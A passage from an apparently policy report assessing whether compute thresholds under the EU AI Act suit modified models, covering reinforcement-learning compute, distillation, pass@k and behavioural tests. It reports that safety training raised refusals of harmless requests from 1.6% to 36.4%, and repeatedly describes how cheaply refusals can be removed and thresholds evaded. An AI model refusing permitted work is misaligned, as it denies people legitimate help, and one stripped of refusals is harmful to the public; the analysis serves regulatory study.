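Small sets of reasoning examples can also make a model more cautious. The safety dataset STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, the same number as s1, according to *ThinkSafe* (2026). *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model on STAR-1 raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 1.6% to 36.4%. Measured by compute alone, this run would look much like one that taught the model to solve contest problems.

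*DeepSeek-R1* warns that better reasoning can make a model's harmful plans more workable, but the warning concerns R1, not what distillation adds to a student model. The best indirect evidence is LIMO, in which training a chat model only on mathematics raised its GPQA Diamond score from 48.0% to 66.7%. If reasoning habits carry over to biology and chemistry, a modifier could make a model more useful for dangerous science without training it on any. But when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 114,000 examples that did include science, its score fell to 42.9%, so the carry-over isn't dependable. Some apparent gains in science may also be superficial. One small model that Yu, Liang and colleagues tested rose from 16.2% to 29.6%, but guessing gets 25%, so part of the improvement was probably learning to give an answer in the expected form.

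Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from helping someone through a laboratory procedure. A more direct experiment would be to fine-tune a chat model on the published s1 examples and test its refusals and its performance on hazardous tasks before and after. The training would cost about $14, so testing would account for nearly all of the expense.

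## What reinforcement learning adds for its compute

Someone with no stronger model to copy can still use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning if they can check its answers. DeepSeek's R1, which produced the solutions used to train s1.1, acquired much of its reasoning this way. Small reinforcement learning runs fall as far below the one-third threshold as the fine-tuning described so far, but the largest do not.

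### One training step

The model makes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. A checker then scores them, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and A is the attempt's advantage. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A right attempt counts for more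 when right attempts are rare, so if only one of the 16 had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87.

If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the scores, even though the attempts used compute.

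### Counting the operations

Generating an attempt takes 2 operations per weight per token, because the model only runs forwards. Learning from it takes the usual 6. If the model learns once from every attempt, the total is

C ≈ 8 × P × D

where D is the number of tokens in all the attempts. Some methods also run each attempt through a frozen copy of the original model, to stop the trained one from drifting too far, which adds another 2.

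A reinforcement learning run in which a 32-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, writing 8,000 tokens per attempt, produces 1.28 billion tokens. Generating them takes 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP and training on them takes 2.5 × 10^20, which adds up to about 3.3 × 10^20, or some 70 times the compute of the s1 fine-tuning run. But training a model of this size on 18 trillion tokens takes 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning run uses only about a ten-thousandth of the original compute. It would have to be 3,500 times larger to meet the one-third rule.

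Estimates from chip-hours can overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at ordinary training. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in original training. At 5–20%, the example takes 460 to 1,840 hours on one H100, or roughly $900 to $3,700 at $2 an hour. A modifier who assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

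The European Commission's broader count, for systemic-risk models, seems to include generating the attempts, but the narrower count for other models can be read either way. The annex's general method multiplies the number of full passes, each one forward and one backward, by the operations in a pass. Generation involves no backward passes, which favours leaving it out. However, the update can't happen without the attempts, and the model has to keep generating new ones as its weights change.

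In the example, leaving generation out lowers the total from 3.3 to 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a difference about as large as the error the Commission tolerates. The omission matters more when the modifier discards most of the attempts. If the model learned from only one attempt in ten, generation would take 20 operations per weight for every 6 used in learning, and the broader count would be over four times the narrower one. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 768 attempts at each problem just to grade its difficulty, and a modifier using the narrower count could probably leave out all of that compute.

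### How small a run can be

Thinking Machines found that reinforcement learning with the thinnest possible LoRA can match full fine-tuning, but on an 8-billion-parameter model this still means training about 3 million numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that can train far fewer. It fixes in advance the directions in which the weights can move, and training sets only how far they move in each. Reinforcement learning on just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%.

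Part of that gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, because in another test set-up the same model scored 88.2% before any training. Harder problems give better evidence. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on harder problems, the model's average score across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so training the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

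As with ordinary LoRA, training fewer parameters saves only a little compute, reducing the total from about 8 operations per weight per token to 6. But even if all 90,000 attempts in the GSM8K run had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, the run would have used only about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.002% of the original training compute.

Morris and colleagues explain the result by the information each training method gives the model. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score gives the model at most one bit per attempt. From the 160,000 attempts in the earlier example, the model would therefore receive at most 20 kilobytes of information about what works, for 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable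 Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's compactness to derive mathematical guarantees about how well such training carries over to new problems.

Morris and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions. The size of the update supports this, since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics. However, their results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose original training may have included similar problems.

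### Does it create ability or bring it out?

Researchers try to answer this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 49 points, to 50%, pass@256 would rise by only 8 points, because the model could already solve the problem in most sets of 256 attempts. A large rise in pass@256 would suggest that training had enabled the model to solve new problems.

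*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation widened that range, because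 it brings in another model's ways of reasoning.

These runs may have been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

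Later results suggest that what reinforcement learning adds depends on the test problems and the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On mathematics tests they mostly saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task at which the original model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a programming test, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems.

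The trained model used fewer approaches per question than the original, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used one that hadn't appeared in the original's 16 attempts at the same question. Those approaches weren't necessarily new, since one that the original takes once in 100 attempts would usually be missing from 16. A rise in pass@1024 doesn't necessarily show a new approach either. If training raises the frequency of a valid approach from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the original model could already use that approach.

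Standard reinforcement learning teaches a model little from problems it never solves, because every attempt gets the same score. Before each of three rounds of training, Cai and colleagues added a few worked solutions from a teacher for 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. So a modifier can use a handful of examples to make a problem solvable and then reinforcement learning to make the solution reliable.

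The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds new ability comes from long tasks. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, trained its Composer 2 model on realistic programming work that can take many steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both the average score and the best score over several attempts rising throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor was measuring its own product, partly on its own benchmark, but the result is plausible because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. If a single mistake ruins a 300-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about once in five million attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 20. The task becomes feasible even though the model may have learned nothing new about any single step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference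 cost burden?* (2026) treats this as a real gain, because reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra computing at the time of use would have made possible.

Short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics and small coding problems are probably better described as eliciting abilities the model already has than as adding new ones. For long tasks, this distinction starts to lose its meaning, because nobody can use an ability that shows up once in five million attempts.

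### What the answer changes for a regulator

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has, the original developer could discover most of the danger before release by sampling many attempts at each hazardous task. The modifier's compute would then be a poor predictor of the risk, and the original model's abilities would be a much better one. If reinforcement learning instead creates new abilities, the developer's tests can't reveal them in advance, and someone has to test the model again after a large modification.

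Elicitation can still make a model more dangerous, especially when the user can't easily tell which answers are right. Someone attacking a computer system can try 256 programs and see which one works, so a higher success rate mainly saves them time. Someone trying to produce a pathogen can't easily test 256 laboratory procedures, so a rise in the success rate from 1% to 50% could decide whether the model is useful to them. But no simple program can check a laboratory procedure during training either. The modifier would have to train the model on something easier to score, such as exam questions, and hope that the improvement carried over.

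### What more compute buys

With large enough runs, more compute does reliably buy more ability. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. The model scores 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times that compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

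The curve holds for one model, one method and one set of training problems, and changing any of these can matter more than adding compute. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, which wouldn't change the Commission's compute count. The change made less difference once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their others. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

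Those scores also come from problems similar to the ones in training. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to almost twice the compute, curves fitted to the earlier part predicted mathematics scores well but coding and planning scores less reliably. Training a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same data moved their scores in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. A regulator who knew only the compute of these runs could guess that both models had improved at mathematics, but not how their other abilities had changed.

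Researchers also disagree about how much each increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the returns from a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised the model's score on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more compute at the time of use raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak, partly because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, and expects that better methods have improved the returns since then.

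Leading developers have used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. They report no confirmation from OpenAI, but if they are right, most of the large improvement between those models came from training that a compute test would treat as modification if another company had done it.

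The table compares runs of different sizes. R1-Zero is an experimental forerunner of R1, which DeepSeek trained without worked solutions.

| Run | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 13 trained numbers | At most 0.002% |
| Example with 10,000 problems | 0.01% |
| ProRL | About 2–7% |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% of chip-hours |
| Longest run by Khatri and colleagues | About 6–25% |
| Composer 2.5, including further training on code | About 570% |

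The figures for ProRL and for Khatri and colleagues are rough estimates, made by applying Epoch AI's range of chip speeds to the reported hours. They depend on three assumptions: ProRL used H100s, the newer chips in Khatri and colleagues' run have a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and the original models were trained on 18 and 15 trillion tokens respectively. R1-Zero's share would be perhaps half as large if measured in FLOP, because chips run at lower speeds during reinforcement learning.

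Composer 2.5 is the exception to the pattern of modifications that fall far below the threshold. Cursor built both it and Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor's modification used 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times the one-third threshold. Cursor doesn't explain how it counted, and the 85% includes both reinforcement learning and further training on code. But even if Cursor overstated its own compute tenfold, the modification would still be above the threshold.

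That compute seems to have improved the model considerably. Composer 2.5 had 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as Composer 2, and its score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark. The training also produced behaviour that Cursor hadn't intended. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes giving the model programs with a feature removed and rewarding it for rebuilding the feature. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Skills like these are useful for breaking into software as well as for writing it, so in this case a compute threshold would pick out a modification that deserves a closer look.

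## The case for keeping compute as the test

A compute test handles modifications like Composer 2.5 well. Using several times a model's original training compute takes planning, so a company in Cursor's position knows well in advance that it will cross the threshold. Arguments for the test mostly rest on practical advantages like this one, and few of its defenders think compute measures risk precisely.

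Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute as a test in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute rises with capability, and therefore with risk. They also say it is easy to measure, hard to evade, known in advance, open to outside checks and highest for the firms best able to afford regulation. But they were writing about original training runs, and several of these advantages are smaller when the test applies to modifications.

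### Practical advantages

Someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the number of examples and passes, so they can calculate the compute almost exactly before they start. Reinforcement learning is less predictable because the model's attempts may get longer as it learns, but a run planned at 0.01% of the original compute won't end up at 33%. They can't test the modified model that early, because it doesn't exist yet. Early notice is useful because some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to be in place during training.

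The compute figure is also easy to check. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that providers already have to track training compute to work out their energy use. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the data or the model's design. This would work for large runs, such as one that reaches the one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model, which would take a thousand chips about seven weeks. But the run with 1,000 examples takes one chip 42 minutes. To a cloud company it would look like any other small job, and the modifier could do it on their own hardware. If regulators lowered the threshold far enough to cover such runs, they would largely lose this outside check.

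Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it ends up with a weaker and less risky model. A developer might lower a benchmark score, however, without changing the model much. It is plausible that less compute means a weaker model in original training with a given method. This doesn't hold for fine-tuning, where Ye and colleagues greatly improved a model with 817 good examples and made it worse with 100,000 poorer ones.

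The best practical argument for keeping compute as the test is that a high threshold spares small modifiers from regulatory duties. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that Hugging Face listed over a million models at the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. If one in a hundred of those versions had triggered duties, regulators would have had 800 new providers to supervise. At the time, only about 20 models worldwide had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

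People who cross the one-third threshold can usually afford some paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour and half the H100's peak speed, crossing it costs about $2.4 million for the 70-billion-parameter model. However, the cost falls with the size of the original training run, and for the Commission's example with 600 million parameters it is only about $49,000, which a university research group might spend. Applying the same one-third fraction to large and small models therefore weakens the link between compute and ability to pay.

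### Is a crude filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would then undergo evaluations and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they do a full risk assessment. On this view, a crude measure such as compute should trigger only light duties until better evidence justifies heavier ones.

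Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute is good enough even for this. Two models can have the same training compute while only one has had safety training, and a threshold treats them alike. Better data and methods also keep changing what a given amount of compute achieves. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but they are little help in predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

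Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. Her examples of small models beating large ones compare parameter counts, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Several of the small models came from Cohere, the AI company where she led a research lab. Cohere made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). As an alternative, Hooker proposes examining the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures.

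Heim and Koessler concede much of this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The remaining dispute is whether a crude proxy is good enough for a first stage, and that depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. An evaluation can clear a model that was flagged by mistake, but a risky model that isn't flagged never gets evaluated. There may be few serious misses among original models, because building a leading model has usually taken a great deal of compute, but there are probably many among modifications, since a run that removes refusals can take seconds.

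Heim and Koessler advise against counting fine-tuning compute. Scaling laws relate performance to the compute used in the original training, so they give no basis for adding fine-tuning compute to the total. Re-measuring every modified version would also burden many people for little benefit. Fine-tuning compute was also small, usually around 1% of the original training compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Composer 2.5, where the figure is roughly 570%, shows that it is no longer always small.

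They would rather have developers test the original model with the best available enhancements applied. Regulators could then set the threshold perhaps ten times lower to allow for future enhancements. They expected this to be enough because fine-tuning and similar techniques were unlikely to improve a model as much as several generations of growth in compute would. That expectation already looks too confident in narrow subjects. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics, although GPT-4o stayed well ahead in science.

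Heim's position has since narrowed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report that Heim co-wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, still considers compute the best available proxy for capability before release. But it says the link has weakened as models rely more on synthetic data and on reasoning at the time of use. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell a new model from a modified one. The report now recommends using compute mainly to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A fixed threshold won't do that for long, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if regulators updated the threshold, they would learn little from it about the thousands of people who make small changes to existing models.

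### Deciding who should have foreseen the change

The European Commission argues differently for applying compute to modifications. It too calls compute an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one number. It gives three reasons for placing duties on people who make large modifications. The changes may matter to authorities and companies that build on the model, which justifies documentation. A large modification has probably used a lot of data, which justifies the copyright policy and the data summary. When the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the risk.

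The third reason is that the threshold divides responsibility and doesn't have to measure risk. A dangerous modification can acceptably fall below the threshold, because the original provider should already have accounted for it. This makes the one-third rule much easier to defend, if original providers can foresee what small modifications will do.

Providers can anticipate the effects of small modifications to some extent, because testing them in advance takes little compute. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could repeat the 1,000-example run a thousand times, with different data each time, using 0.02% of the original training compute. OpenAI tested malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before releasing it. Researchers have been publishing on the loss of refusals for years, so no provider can now call it a surprise. Testing modifications that use a third of the original training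 compute would take far more, and a provider could try very few of them.

A small modification can still have unpredictable effects. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before DeepSeek released R1, so it could not have tested how much training on a thousand of R1's solutions would improve its model. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, few developers would have thought to check whether training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation. Merging adds to the problem because public models can be combined in far more ways than anyone could test.

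Foresight also helps only if someone has to act on it. The 70-billion-parameter model isn't a systemic-risk model, so neither its developer nor a small modifier has to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer who has published a model's weights can't take them back after learning of a dangerous modification.

The Commission doesn't explain why the original provider should be able to foresee modifications that use less than a third of the original compute but not larger ones. If foreseeability is the concern, regulators might do better to look at which kinds of modification the provider tested for. A provider that had tested the removal of refusals could stay responsible for it, while someone who used an untested method might take on duties even for a small training run.

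### Compute-equivalent gain

The most direct evidence on how compute relates to improvement is the 2023 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compare techniques by asking how much more original training would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

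CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Researchers trained a second model to check mathematical solutions, using human judgements of each step instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. Under the older method, a model with about 200 times as much original training compute had scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much original training compute. Training the checker took about 0.001% of the original training compute.

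The table gives some of their other estimates. The last column shows how much compute the enhanced model needs to answer a request, compared with the original.

| Enhancement | Training compute, as share of original | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | 0 | Over 9 on many tests | 10× |
| Fine-tuning to browse the web | 0.01% | Over 13 on answering questions | 1× |
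| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles a model wrote and solved | 0.04% | Over 22 on coding | 1× |
| Training a checker to choose among 100 answers | 0.05% | Over 26 on mathematics | 200× |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools | 0.1% | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests | 1× |
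| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 on science and technical subjects; over 67 on mathematics | 1× |

By the same measure, adding a third more ordinary training would give a gain of about 1.33. So the one-third rule applies to modifications whose gain may be only 1.33, but excludes every enhancement in the table, each of which has a gain of at least 5 on some test. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's weakness, because more original training tends to improve a model at almost everything, while most of these techniques help with only a few tasks. But someone who wants one dangerous skill doesn't need the model to improve at everything.

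Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to use more compute, either in training or in running the model, but the pattern is weak for training compute alone. Across their ten single enhancements that involve training, the rank correlation between training compute and gain is about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing the last row's mathematics result with its science result changes this to −0.1. Neither figure is very reliable, because there are so few cases and many of the gains are known only as minimums.

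The individual estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. A gain can be high because extra original training barely helps on a test, rather than because the enhancement is powerful. When they tried to calculate an exact figure for the cleaned scientific text, they got 1,700 on one mathematics test, which they consider implausible. Step-by-step prompting showed smaller gains on newer models. Their compute figures also leave out human work. The checker used 800,000 step-by-step judgements, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

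These estimates come mostly from older models such as GPT-3, but later results suggest that improvements that need little compute haven't become rarer. *LIMO* raised a score on contest mathematics by 40 points with less than a millionth of the original compute per pass. Davidson and colleagues also observed that larger models often gain more from enhancements than smaller ones.

Compute predicts improvement better when the method and the kind of data stay the same. In the web-browsing experiments, using eight times as many human demonstrations improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues' curves for reinforcement learning are similarly regular. The relation does not hold when regulators compare different methods. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 35 times the compute with LoRA weakened refusals less than a small run of full fine-tuning.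 A threshold might therefore be useful for one method on one kind of data, but the one-third rule applies the same fraction to every method and kind of data.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Some defenders of compute thresholds want to repair them. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to make a model more capable while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning it, reusing other models, expanding it, and using more compute when it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists most of these among the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote mainly about thresholds for original models, including the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their repairs could also apply to modifiers, though.

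For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the compute towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original, whether in one run or several. They chose this figure by looking for the smallest increase in training compute that would reliably improve a model. Prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% reduction, which takes 14.4% more compute on the scaling curve they used. The result depends heavily on the curve, as the same reduction would take about 50% more compute on the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Neither curve covers short runs on hand-picked examples, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some fine-tuning methods have greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

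Adding up several runs would still improve on the one-third rule. In the earlier example of four companies that each add 1.5 trillion tokens to the 70-billion-parameter model, the total would pass 15% with the second company. But 15% of that model's training is 2.25 trillion tokens, so adding up runs would not detect small modifications.

Reusing models, for instance through distillation, can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about ten. One of the two fixes Pistillo and Villalobos propose is to regulate any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This could cover a very small modification, but somewhat arbitrarily. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover s1.1, because training its teacher, R1, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It might cover the original s1, which performed worse than s1.1, because s1's teacher was a Google model whose training may well have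 exceeded the threshold.

The other fix is to lower the threshold tenfold for models trained on other models' outputs, which in the EU would mean 10^24 FLOP. If the count included the student's original training, this would cover both s1 and s1.1, since training their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But any distillation into that model would then trigger the duties, regardless of how much compute the distillation used or whether it taught the model chemistry or a polite writing style.

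Expanding a model means adding new, untrained weights to a trained model and then training the larger model. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The lower threshold would mainly catch large projects, since the new weights usually need a lot of training before they improve the model much.

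Their last repair would convert extra compute at the time of use into equivalent training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can be equivalent to about 100 times more training. In principle, this could catch a small modification that made a model reason for much longer, as s1's did. But their normal amount for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is about 10^11 FLOP per request, which is what a 50-billion-parameter model uses to write one token. An ordinary 500-token answer would use 500 times that amount, so the repair would catch unmodified chatbots as well. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use the model. A modifier who publishes the weights cannot control that.

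None of these repairs would reliably catch someone who removes a model's refusals. That person can write 100 examples by hand, so there is no teacher model. The training adds no weights and uses far less than 15% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos designed their repairs for developers who gain capability while avoiding a threshold, and a model that stops refusing may have gained no capability.

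## Measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed

A regulator could test the original and modified models and compare how they behave, instead of counting compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to do this in their study for the Joint Research Centre, one of six that outside experts prepared on general-purpose models. The European Commission says the six studies informed its guidelines, so it probably knew of this option when it chose compute.

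A behavioural test can cover changes that use no training compute. Merging, weight edits and compression all produce a model that can be tested, regardless of how many FLOP they use. How well the test tracks risk depends on which behaviour it measures.

### Scoring a model's abilities

The first method gives each model a capability profile, using scores from a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025). The study uses four broad abilities from a list of 14: attention and search, comprehension and expression, quantitative and logical reasoning, and conceptualisation, which includes learning from examples.

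Average benchmark scores would be a poor basis for a profile, because they depend on how hard the questions are. The companion study therefore recommends ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o graded how much each question demands of 18 abilities and types of knowledge. A grade of 0 means no demand, and the top grade is 5 or more. To score a model's reasoning, testers take the questions at each level of reasoning, leave out any that demand a higher level of something else, and fit a curve to the share the model gets right. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

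Because these levels mean little on their own, the companion study suggests calibrating them against people, so that one person in 10^l could answer a question at level l. A model with a reasoning ability of 3.5 would then score 50% on questions that about one person in 3,200 can answer. At level 5, finding one person who succeeds would mean testing around 100,000, so the top of the scale would have to be extrapolated.

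### Adding up the differences

Once both models have profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

The table applies this to an invented model and three modified versions.

| Model | Attention | Comprehension | Reasoning | Conceptualisation | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
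| Tuned for reasoning | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Refusals removed | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Heavily compressed | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Scores from the Joint Research Centre's companion study give some idea of what these distances mean. Averaged over four abilities, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scores 3.63 and one with 405 billion scores 3.73, so the distance between them is at least 0.4. GPT-4o averages 3.90 and o1 averages 5.33, a distance of at least 5.7. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1 started from GPT-4o, OpenAI produced that distance by training an existing model further.

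A regulator could instead use the largest single difference, which would be 0.7 for the version tuned for reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every ability and successive changes add up. Suppose one modifier raises a model's reasoning by 0.4 and a second raises its comprehension by 0.4. After the second change, the sum rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the largest difference stays at 0.4.

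The sum also counts losses the same way as gains, so the compressed model is as far from the original as the one tuned for reasoning. This fits the Commission's standard, which covers any significant change in generality or capabilities. It fits risk less well, because a developer who removed a model's knowledge of how to build weapons could become a provider as a result of making the model safer. Counting only gains would avoid this, but a regulator would then need a separate measure to detect lost generality.

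Measurement error adds up too. If each score had a typical error of 0.05, two rounds of tests on the same unmodified model would give an average distance of about 0.23. That is more than twice the distance for the model without refusals, so a regulator couldn't distinguish that model from the original.

### Why lost refusals barely show

ADeLe consists mostly of exam questions and other ordinary problems, which a model should answer whether or not it refuses harmful requests. GPT-4o gave no usable grade for 0.9% of the questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them, and ADeLe's developers dropped those questions too. The small distance in the invented example is therefore realistic, and matches Hossain and colleagues' finding that models lose little ability when someone tampers with their refusals.

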